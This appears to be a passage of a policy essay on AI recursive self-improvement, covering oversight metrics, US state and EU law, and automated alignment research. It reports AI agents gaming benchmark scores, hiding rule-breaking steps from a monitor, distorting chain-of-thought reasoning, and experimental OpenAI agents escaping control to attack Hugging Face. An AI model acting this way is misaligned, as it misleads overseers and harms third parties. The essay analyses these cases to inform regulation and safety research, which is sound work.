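To assess whether safeguards keep pace, the paper introduces the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. One way to track this gap is to record defects in AI-written work by how carefully people reviewed it. Suppose agents produce 1,000 changes a week and people review 500 of them. Defects remain in 2% of the reviewed changes and 6% of the others, or 40 in total. If the agents triple their output and people still review 500, the number of remaining defects quadruples to 160, even though the models are no less reliable and the reviewers no less careful. The overall defect rate rises only from 4% to 5.3%, so a regulator should ask for the number of defects as well as the rate.

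In a related test of its checks, the company would instruct a model to sabotage experiments in a sealed copy of its research environment, then count how often its monitoring caught the attempts. The results would show what the monitoring can detect, but not how often models would attempt sabotage unprompted.

Other metrics track whether people or AI systems are making the decisions. Each time a company approves a major training run or a deployment, staff could record whether AI supplied the options, the analysis or a recommendation that people adopted with little change. A company could also keep a list of what its AI systems may do without human approval. This list is especially useful because it requires no estimates. If an agent was only allowed to propose large training runs in March but was allowed to start them without approval in September, the company has handed over a decision, regardless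 of what its productivity surveys show.

Companies are often least willing to share the figures that would be most useful to governments. The paper rates information about AI's role in high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive and fairly difficult to collect, while headcount and the share of spending that goes on compute are much easier to compile. It therefore recommends confidential reporting to governments, possibly as totals for the whole industry. But industry totals would be a mistake for tracking RSI. If one of five companies doubled its pace and the others stayed the same, the average would rise by only 20%, and the government would miss that company's acceleration.

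Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three public measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people and automated systems oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute. The first two produced the figures used in the comparison with OpenAI, on work that Claude "leads" and on transcript review. They help outsiders see how much Anthropic has delegated, but don't show how much faster its models are improving as a result.

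The AI Security Institute's primer was written partly to explain what evidence would help governments and the public keep track. It warns that faster progress could outrun the ability to measure capabilities, assess risks, and develop and test safety measures. Governments could ask companies how long this work takes and compare that with the time between new models. If safety testing takes eight weeks, a company can finish testing one internal model before the next appears when new models arrive every twelve weeks, but not when they arrive every six. Evidence that AI was starting to set research priorities would also matter because, as the primer notes, each generation has more influence over the next as AI does more of the work.

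Assessors also need specific claims to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could prove wrong. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught a model to do well on those tests. An auditor would struggle to verify "the risk is low", but could check a claim like "no model can start a training run without a named person's approval". Regulators could begin by requiring checkable claims like the latter.

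None of this fills the gap in OpenAI's list about when governments should act. The paper's metrics don't include levels at which a government should intervene. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports on a workshop where experts disagreed about how far the automation of AI research could go. Khan's institute has started the *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, working with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies to identify risk thresholds and decide who should respond when a system reaches one.

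### Are the companies writing their own rules?

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would be responsible for the methods of measuring RSI, but it would develop them with the companies and rely on data they supply. Khan considers this the most lasting source of influence in the blueprint, because whoever defines the benchmark for RSI also defines what counts as dangerous. The industry would in effect control even a neutral law if that law relied on the industry's measurements.

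OpenAI calls the state requirements a foundation and wants Congress to go further. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. A federal law with the same core requirements as those state laws would turn industry practice into a national standard.

Much of Anthropic's framework also matches what Anthropic already does. Its policy provides for regular risk reports, and for outside review in some circumstances, so parts of the framework would be a bigger burden on its rivals than on Anthropic. But the framework also includes a power to block deployments, which could stop Anthropic's own models, and fines that rise with a company's global revenue.

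The companies have anticipated the charge. OpenAI writes that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, and that no single company should decide how fast AI develops. Anthropic expects readers to reject some of its proposals but thinks concrete ones are useful even when people dispute them. Khan largely accepts a practical defence as well, that most people who understand frontier AI research work at these companies, so a regulator that refused their help would write worse tests. Khan would take their advice but publish the methods, have independent experts validate them, and leave the final wording to the public body.

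A company's motives don't determine whether its proposal is good, so it makes sense to judge each provision separately. Congress has good reason to accept OpenAI's offer to share RSI measurements with CAISI, because the government could later use that information against the company. Automatic release after a missed deadline mostly benefits developers, and CAISI could collect the measurements just as well without it.

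Congress can also draw on proposals from outside the industry. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. Such a requirement would cover unreleased models too, and it could take effect before CAISI develops a measure of RSI.

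## What laws and government bodies can see and stop today

None of these proposals is law yet. To see what the existing rules cover, suppose an American developer finishes training a model in mid-December 2026. Within weeks, the company's research is moving twice as fast. It uses the model only internally and has no plans to release it, and nobody gets hurt. Of the three state laws on frontier AI, only California's SB 53 is in force. California might not learn about the model for three months, and even then the company might not have to mention the speedup.

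### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers developers' internal use of their AI models. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its safeguards before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also address "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send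 the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of any catastrophic risk "resulting from internal use of its frontier models".

That summary is the state's best chance of learning about the unreleased model. But SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Because the definition doesn't cover faster research, the developer could honestly report that it considers such an incident unlikely and never mention that its research has doubled in speed. Even an accurate summary might not alarm anyone, since METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to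 be low.

A worrying summary might not be shared widely either. SB 53 expressly lets the office and the Attorney General pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but it doesn't mention sharing the summaries on internal use, which are also exempt from the state's public records law. A California Assembly committee analysis lists changes that weakened the bill before it passed, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

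The developer would not have to tell the public anything about this particular model, because California's SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a company deploys a model. The law defines "deploy" as to "make a frontier model available to a third party".

California's compute threshold could also become a problem. In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, algorithms become 27 times as efficient in a year. A developer could then match a model that took $10^{27}$ operations by using about $4 \times 10^{25}$, which is below the threshold. Most frontier developers would probably use the saved compute to train a bigger model, but a smaller one built just for research might fall outside the law. The state's Department of Technology has to recommend any updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and each year after.

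SB 53 gives legal force to whatever a company puts in its framework, so the same event could have legal consequences at one company and none at another. If a framework promised an outside review once the pace of progress doubled, skipping the review would be a violation. A framework that set the threshold at a fivefold speedup, as OpenAI's Critical level does, would require nothing new at twofold. A company can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy, or change the framework and publish its reasons within 30 days.

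SB 53 lets the Attorney General sue for up to $1 million per violation. For comparison, in August an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile of agent use was using model output at a rate of about $1.75 million a year. The law does not let any official suspend a model's internal use or a training run.

An employee might tell the state sooner. SB 53 protects reports by staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, or that it has broken the law. An engineer who notices only that experiments are finishing twice as fast would probably not qualify, because managing that risk isn't the engineer's job and faster research isn't a violation.

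### The attack on Hugging Face

The closest real case so far came in July 2026, when agents running on experimental models that OpenAI was testing internally got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days.

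California found that the attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large break-in can fall outside all four kinds of incident the law covers. Three of them require someone to have been hurt or a catastrophic risk to have caused harm. The fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

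Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In mid-November he sued under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which are older and contain no provisions on AI. They are California's strongest means of stopping internal work because the injunction he seeks could require OpenAI to change how it tests dangerous models or to stop testing them.

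They are slow, though. About four months passed between the attack and the lawsuit, long enough for a company progressing at double its old pace to make what used to be eight months of progress. The case also depended on a victim. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it. Faster research has no victim to report it, and without evidence of harm or deception, Bonta would have had little reason to investigate and a much weaker case.

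It would be easier to act against a developer that had made a misleading public statement. Part of the complaint is that OpenAI had assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control. In the scenario, a developer that denied any speedup could be in more trouble than one that kept quiet. Federal investigators may also be looking at companies' claims. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

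### New York and Illinois from January

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Every three months, a large developer must send a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risks from "the internal use of its frontier models" (quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert by the law firm Wiley). Developers must disclose incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a first violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

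The act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk-management guidance. Keeping a commercial chatbot out of New York would be very hard, but keeping an internal model out would be much easier. A developer could avoid the act by training the internal model elsewhere and not letting staff in its New York office use it.

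Illinois goes further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Companies must also review risks and safeguards "before deployment and significant internal use", according to the summary in Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). They must send the state's emergency agency regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use and report incidents within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

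Two law firms disagree about when the Illinois law takes effect. Cooley gives the date as 1 January 2028, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives it as 1 January 2027, with the audits and some other duties starting in 2028. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The auditors could be the first outsiders with a legal right to examine a developer's internal workings. They need expertise in frontier-model safety and can't have a financial conflict of interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. But they assess whether the company substantially complies with the act and whether its internal controls work, and they don't have to measure the speed of its research. An auditor might learn that research had doubled in speed and still have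 nothing to report if the company's framework didn't treat doubling as a reason to act. The audit also comes too late for the scenario. By January 2028 the model would be more than a year old, and at double the old pace the company would have made over two years' worth of progress.

### The EU's powers begin at the market

The European Union has much stronger powers than any US state, but most of them apply only once a company puts a model on the market. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, has imposed duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act presumes that models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations pose systemic risk, and their providers must evaluate and secure them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

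The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's limit for a single violation.

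But the act excludes research, testing and development on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The act's recitals guide how courts interpret it. Under one of them, the duties also shouldn't apply to a provider's own model used for "purely internal processes", unless those processes are essential to providing a product or service to others or affect people's rights.

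The word "essential" could matter for RSI because, if the unreleased model writes most of the code for the company's next commercial model, the AI Office could argue that its use is essential to a product. The company would reply that this is ordinary product development, which the act does not regulate. The company has the easier argument, since almost all research at an AI developer eventually contributes to a product, and a broad reading of "essential" would leave little of the research exclusion.

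The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply, goes somewhat further into development. Companies that sign it agree to assess systemic risks, including loss of control, throughout a model's lifecycle, and to consider capabilities such as automating AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. But these commitments concern models that a company brings to the European market, so regulators might not see a model that it never intends to sell there.

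The AI Office would probably get its first good chance to learn about the internal model when the company launched a successor. It could then ask how the company had developed the successor, and the answers might reveal the internal model. If the successor took six months to build, the AI Office would be six months late. It could keep the successor out of Europe until the company fixed any problems, which is strong leverage over a company that wants European customers, but it could not order the company to stop using the internal model in California.

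### Testing by invitation

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute have technical staff who could interpret evidence of a research speedup, but neither can require companies to disclose it. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards and doesn't regulate companies. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST says was created after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025. CAISI has no statute of its own, so no permanent law guarantees its budget or staff, and a future administration could reorganise it again.

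In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were renegotiated and remain in place, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI therefore works with most of the companies that could build the model in the scenario. But the agreements are voluntary and centre on evaluations before deployment, so a developer that doesn't plan to deploy a model wouldn't normally submit it. CAISI also lacks an established way to measure RSI, which is one reason OpenAI wants Congress to give it that job.

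The UK institute is in much the same position. It tests models before release because developers let it, and it has no legal power to demand a model, inspect a company or block a launch. If the developer chose to share its internal data, the institute's staff could use their expertise to assess whether research had really doubled in speed, and warn ministers within days. But a company with a large lead has commercial reasons not to share it.

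### The White House and Congress

An executive order, such as the AI order that the White House issued in June 2026, tells federal agencies what to do. It can direct CAISI to offer tests or tell departments which models to buy, but it can't force a private developer to hand over a model unless Congress has already given an agency that power.

On 29 September President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it has four layers:

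1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

On paper, the accord reaches further into a company than the EU's rules do, because it covers training and doesn't depend on a release. If the developer in the scenario had signed the accord and kept to it, its own controls might detect the new capabilities within days, and an outside auditor could learn of them later. But these reports go to the board, and the accord doesn't require the company to tell the government.

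The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord could still have some indirect legal effect, because a state attorney general could treat it as deception if a company falsely tells customers that it has the four layers. The only binding document that Mascellino reports from that day was an order telling federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

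Congress has several bills but has not passed a law. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require audits of the largest developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). For overseeing recursive self-improvement, two audits a year would be a big improvement on one. But if the freeze applied to state laws on frontier AI before federal auditors were ready, California would lose the summaries on internal use that it already receives.

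In July Obernolte turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would set national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and its requirements would vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again.

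### Who would learn of the model, and who could stop it

The table applies each set of rules to the unreleased model.

| Rules or body | Status in December 2026 | Who would learn, and how soon | Who could demand evidence | Who could stop internal use | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services, in about three months, if the company's risk assessment mentions it | Attorney General, by subpoena | No one under SB 53; a court under older laws, after months | $1 million per violation |
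| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Department of Financial Services, in a quarterly summary, if the model has a link to New York | Attorney General, when enforcing the act | No agency directly | $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027 (2028 according to Cooley) | State emergency agency, in regular summaries; auditors from 2028 | Auditors; Attorney General | No agency directly | $1 million, then $3 million |
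| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | AI Office, probably when a successor reaches the market | AI Office, for models on the market | No one, if the use is purely internal | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| CAISI and UK AISI | Voluntary | Either body, whenever the developer chooses | No one | No one | None |
| White House Accord | Voluntary since September 2026 | The company's auditor and board committee | The board committee | The company itself | None |

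The timing depends on when the company carries out and reports its assessments. If it sent California a summary the day before staff began using the model, the next summary could be three months away, or longer if the company had agreed to a slower schedule.

A modest change to SB 53 would help a lot. California could require each summary to state how much of the company's research is now led by AI, and whether the company thinks its progress has sped up since the previous summary. Officials would still have no power to stop anything, but they would know when to use a subpoena.

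### Does it matter what happens before release?

Some researchers disagree that governments should focus on what happens inside AI companies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They want institutional reform, and they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks to be societal resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

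Suppose a new medical capability takes a year to develop and three years to spread through hospitals. Doubling the speed of development cuts the total from four years to three and a half. If most of AI's effects arrive this way, a government that learns about an unreleased model six months late hasn't lost much, and it might do better to spend its money on preparing hospitals, banks and power companies. The three researchers also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. The tests of AI research suggest the same gap. If it persists, it is a reason to doubt that doubling the speed of development would soon lead to a runaway loop.

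Another practical advantage of resilience is that governments can work on it without settling how fast any company is moving. Better hospital security is useful whether Anthropic's acceleration is 1.4 or 1.9.

People who expect the decisive events to happen inside AI companies reply that some of the worst risks don't depend on anyone adopting AI. Anthropic's essay on full RSI warns that small alignment flaws could grow from one generation of AI systems to the next, and this could happen entirely inside one company. If acceleration compounds as Cotra's forecast assumes, a developer could go from building useful AI research assistants to building superintelligence within a year, which is less time than most organisations take to replace their software. The developer would already have made the most important choices about how to train a product by the time the public saw it.

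The attack on Hugging Face supports both sides. OpenAI's experimental agents did damage without being released, having customers or changing how society uses AI, so slow adoption offered no protection. But OpenAI says it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control of the agents. In this case, an outside organisation's ability to notice an attack was more useful than the developer's own monitoring or the reporting rules in SB 53.

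Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are probably right that most of AI's economic effects will arrive slowly, and that governments have neglected resilience. Their argument is weaker for a model used only inside the company that built it, because such a model could attack other companies or shape its successor without anyone outside adopting it. Resilience also takes time to build. A water company that needs a year to replace vulnerable software can be ready for a hacking capability that is a year away. If AI research doubles in speed and the capability arrives in six months, someone needs to warn the water company, and at present only the AI developer's own staff are certain to know.

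## Directing AI research labour toward safety

A developer whose research has doubled in speed can still choose whether its AI researchers make the next model more capable or work on securing, monitoring and aligning it. Assigning them to safety work doesn't require a new law or a rival's consent, so a company could start today. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), sees two main ways to influence recursive self-improvement and favours combining them. Developers can direct the research toward alignment and monitoring, or they can coordinate to slow down.

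Steering research in this way is an example of differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002, and it also applies outside AI, for example to vaccines and pathogens. In OpenAI's version, as Lehane describes it, each generation of AI should help make the next one safer, better aligned and easier to control, "not simply more capable". Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, calls the broader project "AI for AI safety".

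The word "relative" is important. Suppose that at the old pace people would need $W$ years to learn how to control some dangerous capability, and that the capability itself is $T$ years away. If AI makes the safety work $s$ times faster and the capability work $c$ times faster, safety arrives first only if

$$\frac{W}{s} < \frac{T}{c}, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{s}{c} > \frac{W}{T}.$$

If the remaining safety work would take ten years ($W$) and the capability is four years away ($T$), safety work has to speed up more than 2.5 times as much as capability work to finish first. Doubling the speed of both would leave five years of safety work and two years until the capability arrives, so the safety work would still finish too late.

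### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents did safety research largely on their own. The agents worked on a small version of a problem that people will face once AI systems know more than they do. In this version, a teacher that makes mistakes has to train a more capable student. The student can end up better than the teacher if it uses its own knowledge to work out where the teacher is wrong, instead of copying the mistakes.

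The teacher was a language model with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the student had four billion. Their main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The floor is the teacher's own accuracy. The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches after training on the correct answers. The score is the share of the gap that the student recovers when it learns only from the teacher:

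$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a student that reached 70% would have recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best of these recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days, a combined 800 hours, proposing ideas, running experiments, and sharing their findings and code. They recovered 97% of the gap and cost about $18,000.

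The agents weren't obviously cheaper than people. Two researchers working eight hours a day for seven days at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid in a later study, would have cost about $17,000. But a company can start another ninety agents in an afternoon, much faster than it could hire ninety alignment researchers.

People chose the problem and built the scoring. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as tools for inspecting a model's internals. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these hints the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the humans. This supports Lambert's point that copies of one model tend to think alike. Agents given more detailed guidance, in the form of a fixed workflow, did worse than agents that planned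 their own work.

### Does the 97% hold up?

The agents could submit answers as often as they liked and got a score each time. Some trained the same model with many random seeds and kept whichever scored highest by chance. Others changed their answer to a single test question and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but with unlimited feedback even honest trial and error fits a method to the test, so the 97% figure is probably too high.

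On new problems, which are a fairer test, the agents' best method needed some retuning but recovered 94% of the gap in judging mathematics answers and 47% in judging code, about twice the human baseline. Their second method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at code.

Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates where the teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects its answers using the student's own predictions. Those predictions were too weak on the production data to correct much, so the result rose by only half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's blog post calls this the agents' most effective method, but the paper identifies it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap in the small experiment. The failure is evidence that such methods don't transfer automatically, but the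 most effective method may not have been tested at production scale.

### Problems without a score

Wen and colleagues could measure the gap because they had the correct answers, which they hid from the agents. People supervising a system that knows more than they do don't have the correct answers, so they can't compute the ceiling or tell how much of the gap a method has closed.

The experiment is good evidence that agents can search for solutions once somebody has turned a safety concern into a number, but much weaker evidence that they can do that first step themselves. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the main bottlenecks are this step and deciding which research directions matter. Writing in March, Africa did not expect AI to replace human judgement in either task within 18 months. METR's November tests, in which models failed to design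 useful AI evaluations, support this view.

Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods will also let people train agents on tasks they can't easily grade, such as scoping a research project. That might work, but Anthropic would have to trust the method on the tasks where it is hardest to check.

Many safety problems do have scores, though. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known failures of small models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents' score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap to a perfect score that they closed on each. A method that left any benchmark unchanged would score zero, which made it hard to succeed by overfitting one test. The best methods closed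 between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success. For all ten failures, they also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose methods, did worse than the agents. On deception, human proposals closed 20% of the gap on average, compared with 85% for the agents. This exaggerates the difference, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents made more than 150 attempts. According to Anthropic, the agents' best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human one.

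Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 fix the same ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. In 60 hours Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. This is the closest anyone has come to showing what Lehane describes. But Anthropic's production training must address many failures the study didn't measure, and nobody tested whether Sonnet 5's fixes would survive extensive further reinforcement learning. Pachocki warns that such training can undo alignment, because a model that has to achieve very hard objectives may learn to distort its aligned-seeming thoughts to suit them.

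### What steering depends on

Steering can keep RSI safe only if four things are true:

1. AI can do useful safety research.
2. People can check that research.
3. Developers give it enough compute.
4. The results arrive before the capabilities they have to contain.

Anthropic's experiments support the claim that AI can do useful safety research, at least on failures that people already know how to measure. Pachocki raises a different difficulty: progress on alignment has been closely intertwined with general AI progress. Training models on people's judgements of their answers is an alignment method that was also key to building the first AI assistants. Alignment work has also depended on general progress, since developers could only start monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem, once they had built models that reason.

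Safety research can raise $c$ as well as $s$ in the inequality, and some of it can't begin until capabilities improve. This makes steering less efficient, but it can still work. For example, a better way to detect sabotage probably improves safety much more than it improves the next model's capabilities. A developer that wanted to steer would therefore also have to choose among safety projects, favouring those that do least to make models stronger.

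### Can people check the work?

Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument that automated research is dangerous when catching its errors depends on flawed human judgement. The August study mostly used benchmarks to judge the work, and agents still tried to cheat. A monitoring model checked about 1,600 transcripts and found cheating attempts in 2.4%, including some in which agents hid a rule-breaking step from the automated reviewer. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's misbehaviour still tends to show in its written reasoning.

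OpenAI avoids training on the chain of thought so that models have no direct incentive to hide anything there, but Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on it less and less for monitoring. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. Pachocki hopes that monitors with direct access to a network's internals will help, and expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

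Checking an idea usually takes less work than coming up with it. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. Chen and colleagues made checking easier by requiring each agent to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results, and a monitor rejected code that didn't match the description. This stops an agent from inventing a justification afterwards, but an honest description can still contain a mistake that no reader notices. Anthropic expects checking to get harder if agents' ideas become what it calls "alien science", which people can't easily follow.

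### How much compute does safety get?

Developers disclose little about how much of their staff or compute they devote to safety. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at one of five large developers and less than 1% at another, with the other three in between. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then to align superintelligent AI, but less than a year later it dissolved the team responsible. Anthropic has proposed that developers publish how they divide their compute, yet it cancelled the part of METR's assessment that was looking into this.

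Published research is a poor measure of how much of their research labour companies direct toward safety. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* used a language model to classify companies' publications based on their titles, and cautions against comparing Google DeepMind's index of papers with the posts that OpenAI and Anthropic choose for their websites. Defining safety work is also a problem for any target. A company that promised 30% of its compute to safety could count work on getting models to follow instructions, which customers want anyway.

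The share of staff working on safety will matter less as agents do more of the work. If 3% of employees work on safety and every employee gets the same number of agents, safety gets 3% of the agents, and $s/c$ stays about the same. To change the ratio, a company has to give its safety researchers a larger share of agents and chips than their share of staff.

Small experiments are affordable. The April experiment cost less than three days of agent use by an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile. Compute becomes a constraint when researchers need to test a method on a production model, a test the April method failed. Public funding can support the smaller work. Britain's Alignment Project has made 60 grants and brought total support for alignment research to £27 million, according to UK AISI. A year of agent use by twenty such OpenAI researchers would cost about the same.

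### Will it arrive in time?

AI seems likely to speed up capability research more than safety research by default. Anthropic notes that alignment research often involves fuzzier problems than capabilities research, and Pachocki writes that current algorithms generally improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-quantify ones. If so, $s/c$ starts below 1, and a company has to steer considerable AI labour toward safety just to keep the two level.

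Pachocki reports meaningful progress, with GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but acknowledges that alignment may not sufficiently outpace general intelligence. Pachocki thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more pessimistic. It thinks high confidence in aligning superintelligence is more than a year or two away, even with AI's help, and calls the companies' plans for using that help "nebulous" (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Sequent, a new alignment research organisation, thinks the labs' experimental programmes are unlikely to provide confidence before someone trains a superintelligent system (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). Sequent would ideally have a proof of safety first, but expects to settle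 for much less.

Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope self-improving AI will itself produce the safety breakthrough. Pachocki gives a reason to take this seriously. Without help from more powerful AI, he argues, researchers probably won't soon develop a satisfactory theory of how models generalise to new situations. But developers would then have to build the more powerful AI before they have the theory. This works only if there is a stage at which AI is good enough to solve the problem but not yet dangerous enough to need the solution, and if developers stay at that stage long enough to use it.

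Pachocki's strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against other people's AI, for example to secure computer systems. Using AI for defence is also differential technology development, and it can begin before there is a theory of alignment. But Pachocki thinks developers mustn't use this argument as an excuse for recklessness. Slowing capability work would improve the odds more directly, by lowering $c$.

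### Co-improvement

Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, researchers at Meta, object to making full automation the goal. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), they want developers to build AI that is good at doing research with people, from choosing problems to analysing errors. Developers would create benchmarks for collaboration and train models on them, much as they have done for coding. Human researchers should get better too. The eventual result would be "co-superintelligence", in which AI raises people's abilities along with its own.

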